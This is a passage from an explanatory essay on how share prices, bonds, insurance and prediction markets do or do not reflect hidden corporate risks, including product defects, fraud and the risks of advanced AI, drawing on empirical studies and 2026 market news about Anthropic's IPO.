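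Short sellers also pay a fee to borrow shares. If the market puts the chance of a defect at 2% and a short seller correctly puts it at 30%, the expected gain in the hypothetical company is about 2.8% of the share price. A borrowing fee of 0.5% a year would use up that gain in less than six years, and a defect can stay hidden longer than that. Takata's false test data went back about 13 years before its first multimillion-vehicle recall. Gromb and Vayanos, in a survey of research on these limits, note that lenders also restrict how much traders can borrow.

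Short selling can also become unprofitable if it leads managers to fix the problem. *Feedback Effects and the Limits to Arbitrage* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2012) models managers who learn from the share price and correct problems that traders have noticed. These corrections raise the company's value, which helps buyers but hurts short sellers, so bad news enters prices more slowly than good news. If a fall in the share price led a manufacturer to redesign a dangerous part, the short seller who caused the fall might lose money because the redesign prevented a disaster.

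Some short sellers avoid many of these problems by publishing what they know. Ljungqvist and Qian, in *How Constraining are Limits to Arbitrage?*, found that traders with little capital researched overvalued companies extensively and profited from correcting the price, even where short selling was severely restricted. Once they publish convincing evidence, existing shareholders sell, so the short sellers do not have to move the price themselves or wait for a scandal.

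Traders learned of at least one safety flaw from a short seller. In August 2016 the short-selling firm Muddy Waters published security researchers' evidence that hackers could interfere with heart implants made by St. Jude Medical. St. Jude's shares fell 5% that day. The company disputed the report and sued, but in January 2017 the FDA confirmed vulnerabilities.

### Old news and false news

Information can be public for months before most investors notice it. Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev documented an extreme example in *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (2001). On Sunday, May 3, 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about two proteins that had shrunk tumours in mice. Shares in EntreMed, the small company with rights to the discovery, had closed at about $12 on Friday. They opened at $85 on Monday and closed near $52. Other biotechnology shares rose too. The journal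 *Nature* had published the findings more than five months earlier, and the *Times* had covered them in a less prominent article, but EntreMed's price had moved far less then.

The front-page story added enthusiastic quotes from prominent scientists, but these could hardly justify a fourfold rise. Investors who can overlook a possible cancer treatment in *Nature* can also miss a safety warning in a specialist journal. This is more likely with a small company than with one like Merck, which dozens of analysts followed.

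Investors can also react to false news. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs what happened on September 8, 2008, after an undated article about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy resurfaced on a Florida newspaper's website. An employee of a financial information company found it and sent a summary to the Bloomberg news service.

| Time | Event | Share price |
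|---|---|---|
| Previous close | – | $12.30 |
| 10:53 a.m. | The summary goes to Bloomberg | $11.85 |
| 11:00 a.m. | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
| 11:07 a.m. | Nasdaq halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 a.m. | Bloomberg reports United's denial | Halted |
| 12:30 p.m. | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | – | $10.92 |

A careful reader should have realized the article was old, because it gave the share price as 97 cents. At the low, United had lost about $1.2 billion in market value. Shares of four other large airlines fell 26% to 32% at their lowest and ended the day down 2.5% to 5.3%.

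The shares took about a week to recover fully. Carvalho and colleagues compared United's share price with one predicted from the S&P 500, an airline index and the price of oil. After three trading days, the actual price was still lower than ordinary noise could explain, and it reached the predicted level only on the seventh. They looked for evidence that the false story had made the shares harder to trade or raised doubts about United's access to credit, but found none. The same kind of comparison showed lasting effects at the four other airlines. However, all five comparisons cover the same few days around the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, when investors across the market were very nervous.

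Most of the fall came in the first few minutes, before Bloomberg had shown the headline on its terminals, so traders were selling without checking the story. A fast reaction to a report of a dangerous product is therefore weak evidence that investors have understood it. The slow recovery also means a price can be wrong for days after everyone has the correct facts.

### Who brings bad news out

Despite these obstacles, short sellers find some misconduct early. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied companies that had misrepresented their financial statements. Short selling rose above normal over the 19 months before the public found out, and it rose more when the misconduct was severe. Heavier short selling was associated with faster discovery and a less inflated share price while the deception lasted.

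Short sellers may not have caused the faster discovery, because a clumsy fraud is easier for everyone to notice. They also had the advantage of quarterly accounts, which public companies have to publish and in which a false figure often fits badly with the others. They would lack this advantage with most safety defects, because no such regular record exists for a rubber seal or a flight-control program.

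Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, identified who first exposed alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 216 shareholder lawsuits, selected using filters to remove frivolous claims, and read about 800 news articles on each. They then excluded cases revealed by the company's own management or board, which left 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
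|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Analysts | About 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

The share price fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the revelation, which suggests that the researchers had usually found the right date. The order of the top five is not reliable, though. Employees exposed about 26 frauds and short sellers about 22, a difference that could easily be chance. The count for short sellers also includes cases with no direct evidence that they exposed the fraud, because the researchers credited them whenever short selling in the three months before the revelation was more than three standard deviations above its level in the previous year. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the media's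 share rose to almost a quarter.

Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern partly by citing Hayek. Employees, analysts and industry regulators come across evidence of fraud in their normal work, while a short seller has to search for it. One case, at the electric utility Northeast Utilities, began with an employee trying to maintain safety standards. This explanation should apply to defects at least as well as to fraud, because the engineers who test a product see its faults first.

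Employees have little reason to speak up, however. Of those who did and gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, forced to resign or given significantly different duties. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14% to 15% of auditors at companies where someone else exposed it.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Those percentages imply only about 17 healthcare cases, seven of them exposed by employees, but the difference is statistically significant.

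A 2015 US law offers similar rewards for reporting car safety defects. In 2021 NHTSA made its first award, of more than $24 million, to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported engine problems. In most industries, engineers get no comparable reward for reporting a defect unless it involves fraud against the government.

All of these percentages describe misconduct that somebody eventually exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much stays hidden by looking at former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Those companies had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which uncovered frauds that had begun earlier. Comparing them with other companies suggests that normally only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. Dangerous products may be discovered more often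 because they eventually injure people, but discovery through injuries comes too late to be a warning.

### What employees write about their companies

Employees who would never contact a regulator may still complain anonymously online. *Crowdsourced employer reviews and stock returns* (Green, Huang and colleagues, 2019) analyzed more than a million reviews of over 1,200 companies on the recruiting site Glassdoor. Companies whose ratings improved had significantly higher share returns than companies whose ratings fell. Most of the effect came from current employees' reviews, and it was stronger for employees working in the same state as the headquarters. Returns were related to employees' views of senior management and their own career prospects, but not to their views of work-life balance. This suggests the reviews contain information about the business that share prices did not yet reflect.

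Employee reviews also contain signs of misconduct. Makridis and Zhou, in *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, found that employees likely to have inside knowledge lowered their ratings during the misconduct, and that those ratings helped predict it. Campbell and Shang (2022), in *Tone at the bottom*, built risk measures from the text of reviews. These measures were associated with later whistleblower complaints after controlling for the company's size, performance, past violations, press coverage and overall Glassdoor rating.

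The closest evidence on safety comes from *The Informed Insider*, which used more than 4.3 million Glassdoor reviews to estimate the quality of what S&P 1500 companies sold between 2008 and 2023. The researchers trained a model on companies that also had independent customer satisfaction scores, then applied it to the rest. The estimates helped predict product recalls.

A company with careless production will have more recalls and more complaints from staff, but a serious hidden defect may not show up in those complaints. Boeing had about 150,000 employees in 2018, and only a small group of them knew how MCAS behaved when a sensor failed. Even if everyone in that group had written a bad review of the company, its average rating would hardly have changed.

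## What share prices say in advance about AI risk

Investors can price in the risk of AI failures without knowing which system has a hidden defect. If they expect companies that rely on AI to have occasional expensive failures, they can pay less for all those companies' shares, with the largest discount for the companies they trust least. Researchers have found some evidence of such discounts for the risk of data breaches, lawsuits and regulation, but very little of it concerns the most advanced AI systems.

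### Poorly rated companies after ChatGPT's release

The model that Ceccarelli and Wang use describes a company by two numbers between 0 and 1. One is its use of AI, z, and the other is how well it manages social risks such as data privacy and product safety, s. The probability of a costly failure is

p = p₀ + η·z·(1 − s)²

Here p₀ is the risk that every company runs, and η measures how much AI adds to it at a badly managed company. The average loss in a failure, ξ, also rises as s falls. The company's value is

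V = (π − p·ξ) / (r + λ)

where π is the expected yearly cash flow without failures and r is the return investors would demand anyway. The extra return λ is a premium for tail risk. It grows with p·ξ², so a rare large loss raises it more than frequent small losses with the same average.

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year, the discount rate is 8%, and each year brings a 2% chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected loss lowers the company's value from $125 billion to $122.5 billion. If investors also demand a risk premium of half a percentage point, the value falls to about $115 billion. The premium lowers the value more than the expected loss does here, but it is easier to dispute. Investors can spread the risk of a data breach at one company, so by standard theory they should demand no premium for it.

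Ceccarelli and Wang tested the model on the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, which drew attention to both the promise and the dangers of AI. They measured s with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, and left out technology companies to study the users of AI rather than its developers. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the abnormal return was −2.9% for the lowest-rated fifth of companies and 1.0% for the highest-rated fifth. After adjustment for size, debt, industry and other differences, the lowest fifth still did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth. The effect was concentrated among companies with high exposure to AI, about 17% of the sample. Privacy and data security were among the ratings that mattered most.

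The gap in share prices could reflect lower expected profits or a higher required return. Analysts did not change their earnings forecasts differently for low-rated companies, which points to the required return. Option prices partly support this explanation. A put option pays out if a share falls below a set price, so the price of puts that pay out only after a very large fall shows how much investors will pay for protection against such a fall. These puts became relatively more expensive at low-rated companies, but the evidence was weak (test statistic −1.83). A measure of how far returns lean towards large losses gave a clearer result (2.34). Neither effect was significantly stronger at companies with high exposure to AI, which Ceccarelli and Wang attribute to noisy data and a smaller sample. The gap in share prices did depend on AI exposure, so the options evidence does not fully match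 it.

Other news could explain the gap, because all the companies share one event date. The window includes a speech by the head of the Federal Reserve, an inflation report and a rise in interest rates. The S&P 500 rose less than 1% over the window, so errors in beta cannot explain much of the gap. But news about interest rates may have hurt low-rated companies in ways that beta does not capture. A second event slightly weakens the case for other news. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the lowest-rated fifth lagged the middle fifth by 0.8 points over three days, again with a statistic of −1.83.

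The last piece of evidence is a return too large for the theory to explain. Among companies with high AI exposure, buying the lowest-rated shares and selling the highest-rated ones short returned about 55% over 2023 and 2024. The same trade returned 16% among the other companies. Ceccarelli and Wang see this as a reward for bearing tail risk, although they caution against relying on its size. For a share priced at 25 times its yearly payout, even a 10% fall on ChatGPT's release would mean the required return had permanently risen by less than half a percentage point a year. The portfolio earned an unexplained return of about 20 points a year, so most of that must have come from something else, such as luck or better business results than expected.

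### Risk in the newspapers

Yanhui Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a risk term. A statistical model sorted them into 18 topics, of which Shen kept 14 and matched them by wording to the seven categories of risk in a database from MIT. Four categories received any weight:

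| Category of AI risk | Did exposure to it earn a reliable premium? |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | Yes |
| Privacy and security | No |
| Malicious actors and misuse | No |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | No |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | No factor to test |
| Discrimination and toxicity | No factor to test |
| Human–computer interaction | No factor to test |

The study therefore provides no evidence on whether investors price the risk of unsafe AI systems. The newspaper covered that risk, and the sample includes an article about a leading researcher's fear of human extinction, but such articles did not form a topic whose vocabulary matched the safety category.

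For each of the four active categories, Shen measured how strongly each share moved with unexpected changes in the amount of news. The 20% of shares that rose most on misinformation news later outperformed the 20% that rose least by 0.49% to 0.57% a month, after adjusting for common factors such as company size. Without the adjustment, the gap was 0.43% a month and not statistically significant. A second method gave a significant premium in all 30 versions Shen tried, but all 30 used the same shares and news.

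The word "misinformation" is also misleading, because the factor comes from a single topic that covers elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. Its peaks coincide with events such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act. Shen interprets an increase in this news as a sign that AI policy is becoming clearer. On that reading, shares that rise with the news do badly when policy is uncertain, so investors would demand a higher return to hold them. But this explanation came after the result, and if investors took the same news as a sign of growing uncertainty, shares that rose on it would offer protection and should earn less.

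Another weakness is that the exposures hardly lasted. In the month after Shen sorted the shares into fifths by exposure, the gap between the top and bottom fifths was only about 5% of its original size. Most of the measured exposure was therefore noise, which makes it harder to believe that investors were demanding a premium for it.

Other work also suggests that investors pay attention to regulation. Kris Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured how much companies discussed AI on calls with analysts. In the ten days after President Joe Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, shares of the companies that discussed AI most lagged shares of those that discussed it least by 1.84%. Campos-Martins (2024), in *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, looked for days when the shares of major American AI companies became unusually volatile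 together, more than movements in the wider market could explain. Those days coincided with acquisitions, new products, and regulations and policies. Volatility can come from rising or falling prices, so it can reflect either hope or fear.

### What companies tell investors

Investors can price a risk more easily if companies disclose it. US rules require listed companies to report material risks, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to a count that Allmendinger and colleagues cite.

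Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these warnings cover the failures that actually happen by sorting incidents and company filings into the same 24 types of risk. Language models did most of the sorting, and their labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100. For each of 1,901 incidents, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

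| Disclosed before the incident | Disclosed afterwards | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 44.5% |
| No | Yes | 5.2% |
| Yes | No | 0.4% |
| No | No | 50.0% |

How often company filings covered a type of risk depended on who bore the harm. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and successful attacks, but only 2% of social system harms, such as damage to elections or to the supply of reliable news. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the type of risk involved when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. It had not disclosed the type involved that same month, when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

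Share prices could be right despite these omissions. If a harm will never cost the company anything, L in the formula for warnings is zero and the price should not reflect it. Disclosure also does not give investors the numbers they need. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which is little help in estimating p or L.

Companies can report major events between their regular filings on a form called an 8-K. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 of these reports about AI and found about two-thirds overwhelmingly positive. The paper proposes a separate 8-K item for AI incidents, modelled on a 2023 rule that gives companies four business days to report a material cyber incident. It also argues that share prices cannot reveal poor disclosure, because they reflect only what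 the market already knows. This holds only until the missing information comes out. Merck's shares fell after the press published its internal emails, which showed that investors had lacked important information.

### Anthropic's first week on the stock market

Until November 2026, investors could not directly buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, the two best-known specialist AI developers. OpenAI is still private. In June it filed confidential paperwork for a share sale but said a listing "may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Anthropic began trading on November 19 at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*), after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

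Five days later, the press reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) summarises a report by the news site Axios, which cited more than two dozen sources.

| Date | News | Anthropic's shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 | Anthropic sets the price for new investors | $83 |
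| November 19 | First day of trading | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 |
| November 20 | Widespread selling of AI shares | −8.5% |
| November 24 | Axios reports the staff warnings | Down 9% in the morning, to below $83 |
| November 25 | High inflation figures and new US tariffs | Down about another 8% |

The fall on November 24 looks like a reaction to the warning, but it may have had other causes. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026), published 24 minutes after trading opened, suggested that buyers were hesitating because of a rival backed by the chipmaker Nvidia and a prominent analyst's warning. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, fell 8%, so the cause probably affected the whole industry. This does not rule out the Axios report, since developers that hold back their models may need less computing power.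 *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that the seven founders had filed to sell $1.96 billion of shares.

An event study cannot separate these explanations. The shares had traded for only three days before November 24, far too few to estimate a beta or normal daily volatility. They also fell almost as far on two of the other days in the table. Some of the warning was old, since Anthropic had already told buyers in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. The new information was that many people who worked with the unreleased models were worried about them.

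OpenAI's risk affects share prices through its listed shareholders. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake then worth about $135 billion, or a little over 3% of Microsoft's value. If a warning had cut OpenAI's value by 10%, Microsoft's shares should have fallen by about 0.3%, far less than they ordinarily move in a day. Alphabet and Amazon, which invested in Anthropic before it listed, are also too large for their share prices to give a clear signal of Anthropic's risk. Japan's SoftBank, another large shareholder in OpenAI, is much smaller, but its share price also reflects its many other investments.

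### Harm larger than the company

Even a perfectly informed market would understate the largest dangers. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, a rule known as limited liability. If a failure would cause harm H and the company is worth V, the most that the risk can take off its value is

p × (the smaller of H and V)

Take a company worth $100 billion with a 1% chance of causing a disaster:

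| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm | Largest fall in company value | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 100% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | 20% |
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | $1 billion | 2% |

Once a disaster would cause more than $100 billion of harm, the share price no longer depends on how much worse it would be. The share price therefore gives the company no reason to spend money to reduce a $5 trillion disaster to a $500 billion one. TEPCO reached this limit after Fukushima.

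Shareholders can lose more when a company is worth more. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion company, so its shareholders could lose ten times as much as those in the table. But much of that value comes from hopes for future profits. A disaster that ended those hopes would wipe out the shareholders without leaving $1 trillion to compensate the victims.

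The limit on shareholders' losses applies to each company separately. If one developer caused a disaster and governments responded by restricting all of them, shareholders in the others would lose money too. An index of AI shares could therefore fall by more than the responsible company was worth, but the fall would measure lost business rather than the harm the disaster caused.

### Why nobody profits from predicting extinction

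Human extinction is an even harder risk for prices to reflect. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Extinction would make shares worthless, but it would do the same to cash, bonds and houses. If humanity survives, the shares will be worth what they would have been anyway. The risk therefore gives the investor no reason to sell shares and hold cash.

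Short selling is also a poor way to bet on human extinction, because a short seller who is right will die before collecting and one who is wrong may lose money. The bet can make money only if other investors become frightened and push prices down before the extinction. This is an extreme form of the problem facing any trader who must wait for others to act. A short seller can profit from a smaller disaster if the stock exchange still works and the other side of the trade can pay.

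An investor who expects extinction has a reason to spend money sooner. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky based a bet on this idea in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in 2030. The bet is effectively a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% a year above inflation. For someone who could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation, it is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is above roughly 35%.

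### The interest-rate test

If many people reasoned in this way, interest rates would rise across the economy. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed this as a test in January 2023. They used a standard relation for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + δ + γ·g

Here ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Extinction risk raises the interest rate r because saving is pointless if nobody survives to spend the money. Rapid growth raises it because people who expect to be rich have less need to save. Very advanced AI should therefore push interest rates up whether it goes well or badly.

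With ρ at 0.5%, γ at 1, growth at 1.5% and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 2%. If AI raised expected growth to 10%, the rate would be 10.5%. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published this argument, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded only about 1.5%, so they concluded that investors did not expect such AI within 30 years. They also found that countries with higher expected growth tended to have higher long-term real rates.

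The test is much better at detecting expectations of explosive economic growth than fear of extinction. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, which would add one percentage point to the real interest rate. The real yield on ten-year US bonds rose by more than three points between late 2021 and October 2023, as the Federal Reserve fought inflation, so a one-point rise due to AI would be hard to pick out. A high rate also would not show whether investors expected wealth or extinction.

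Some effects of AI could even lower interest rates, because workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI may save more, and so may anyone who finds the future harder to predict. The relation above leaves out this precautionary saving. A more basic objection is that rates may reflect the views of investors who have never thought seriously about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anyone who knows better can profit by borrowing cheaply or by betting against long-term bonds. But few people can borrow large sums for 30 years, and a fund that bets against bonds may lose its clients long before it is proved right.

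In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under their test, yields would have risen if each release had made investors expect faster growth or greater danger. In their model, the fall means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes less likely. However, there were only a few major releases in those two years, and over several weeks, news about inflation or central banks could easily outweigh the effect of an AI release on yields.

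### Insurance, catastrophe bonds and prediction markets

An insurance premium reflects the risk of a failure more directly than a share price does, because it does not depend on how profitable the insured company will be. It covers the insurer's expected payments plus costs and a margin. But insurers may refuse to quote a price. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Insurers refuse when they find the risk hard to estimate, or fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once, so a refusal does not show that they think a disaster is likely.

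Existing insurance has a fixed limit, as reactor liability insurance did at the time of Three Mile Island. The same newspaper reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks. That is 0.06% of the harm from a $500 billion disaster, so outsiders could learn almost nothing from the premium about the chance of such a disaster.

Catastrophe bonds could put a public price on AI risk. Investors put up money that they lose if a specified disaster happens, and in return they receive interest well above the safe rate. If a bond pays 6 percentage points extra and investors usually demand three times the expected loss, they put the expected loss at about 2% a year. The money is set aside in advance, so payment does not depend on the solvency of the company that caused the disaster. The insurer Beazley issued the first such bond for cyber attacks in January 2023,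 for $45 million. An AI version would need a trigger that nobody could dispute, which is harder to write for a faulty model than for a hurricane. It could also cover only a limited loss, since the whole catastrophe bond market was worth about $50 billion in 2025.

Prediction markets come closest to showing p directly. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens should cost about 10 cents when traders think the chance is 10%. This works poorly for rare events far in the future. A trader who is sure that a disaster will not happen within ten years can pay 95 cents for the opposite contract and collect $1, a return of only 0.5% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest, few people will make this trade, and the contract on the disaster can stay at 5 cents even if the true probability is close to zero. The price of a contract on extinction would instead be too low, because its buyers could never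 collect, so it should be worth nothing however likely extinction is.

Contracts that end within a year avoid most of these problems. They could pay out if a regulator orders a particular model off the market, or if an AI failure causes more than $1 billion of insured losses. Researchers could then estimate what a forced withdrawal would cost the developer, as Snowberg and colleagues did for election results, though they would need many price movements to have any confidence in the estimate.
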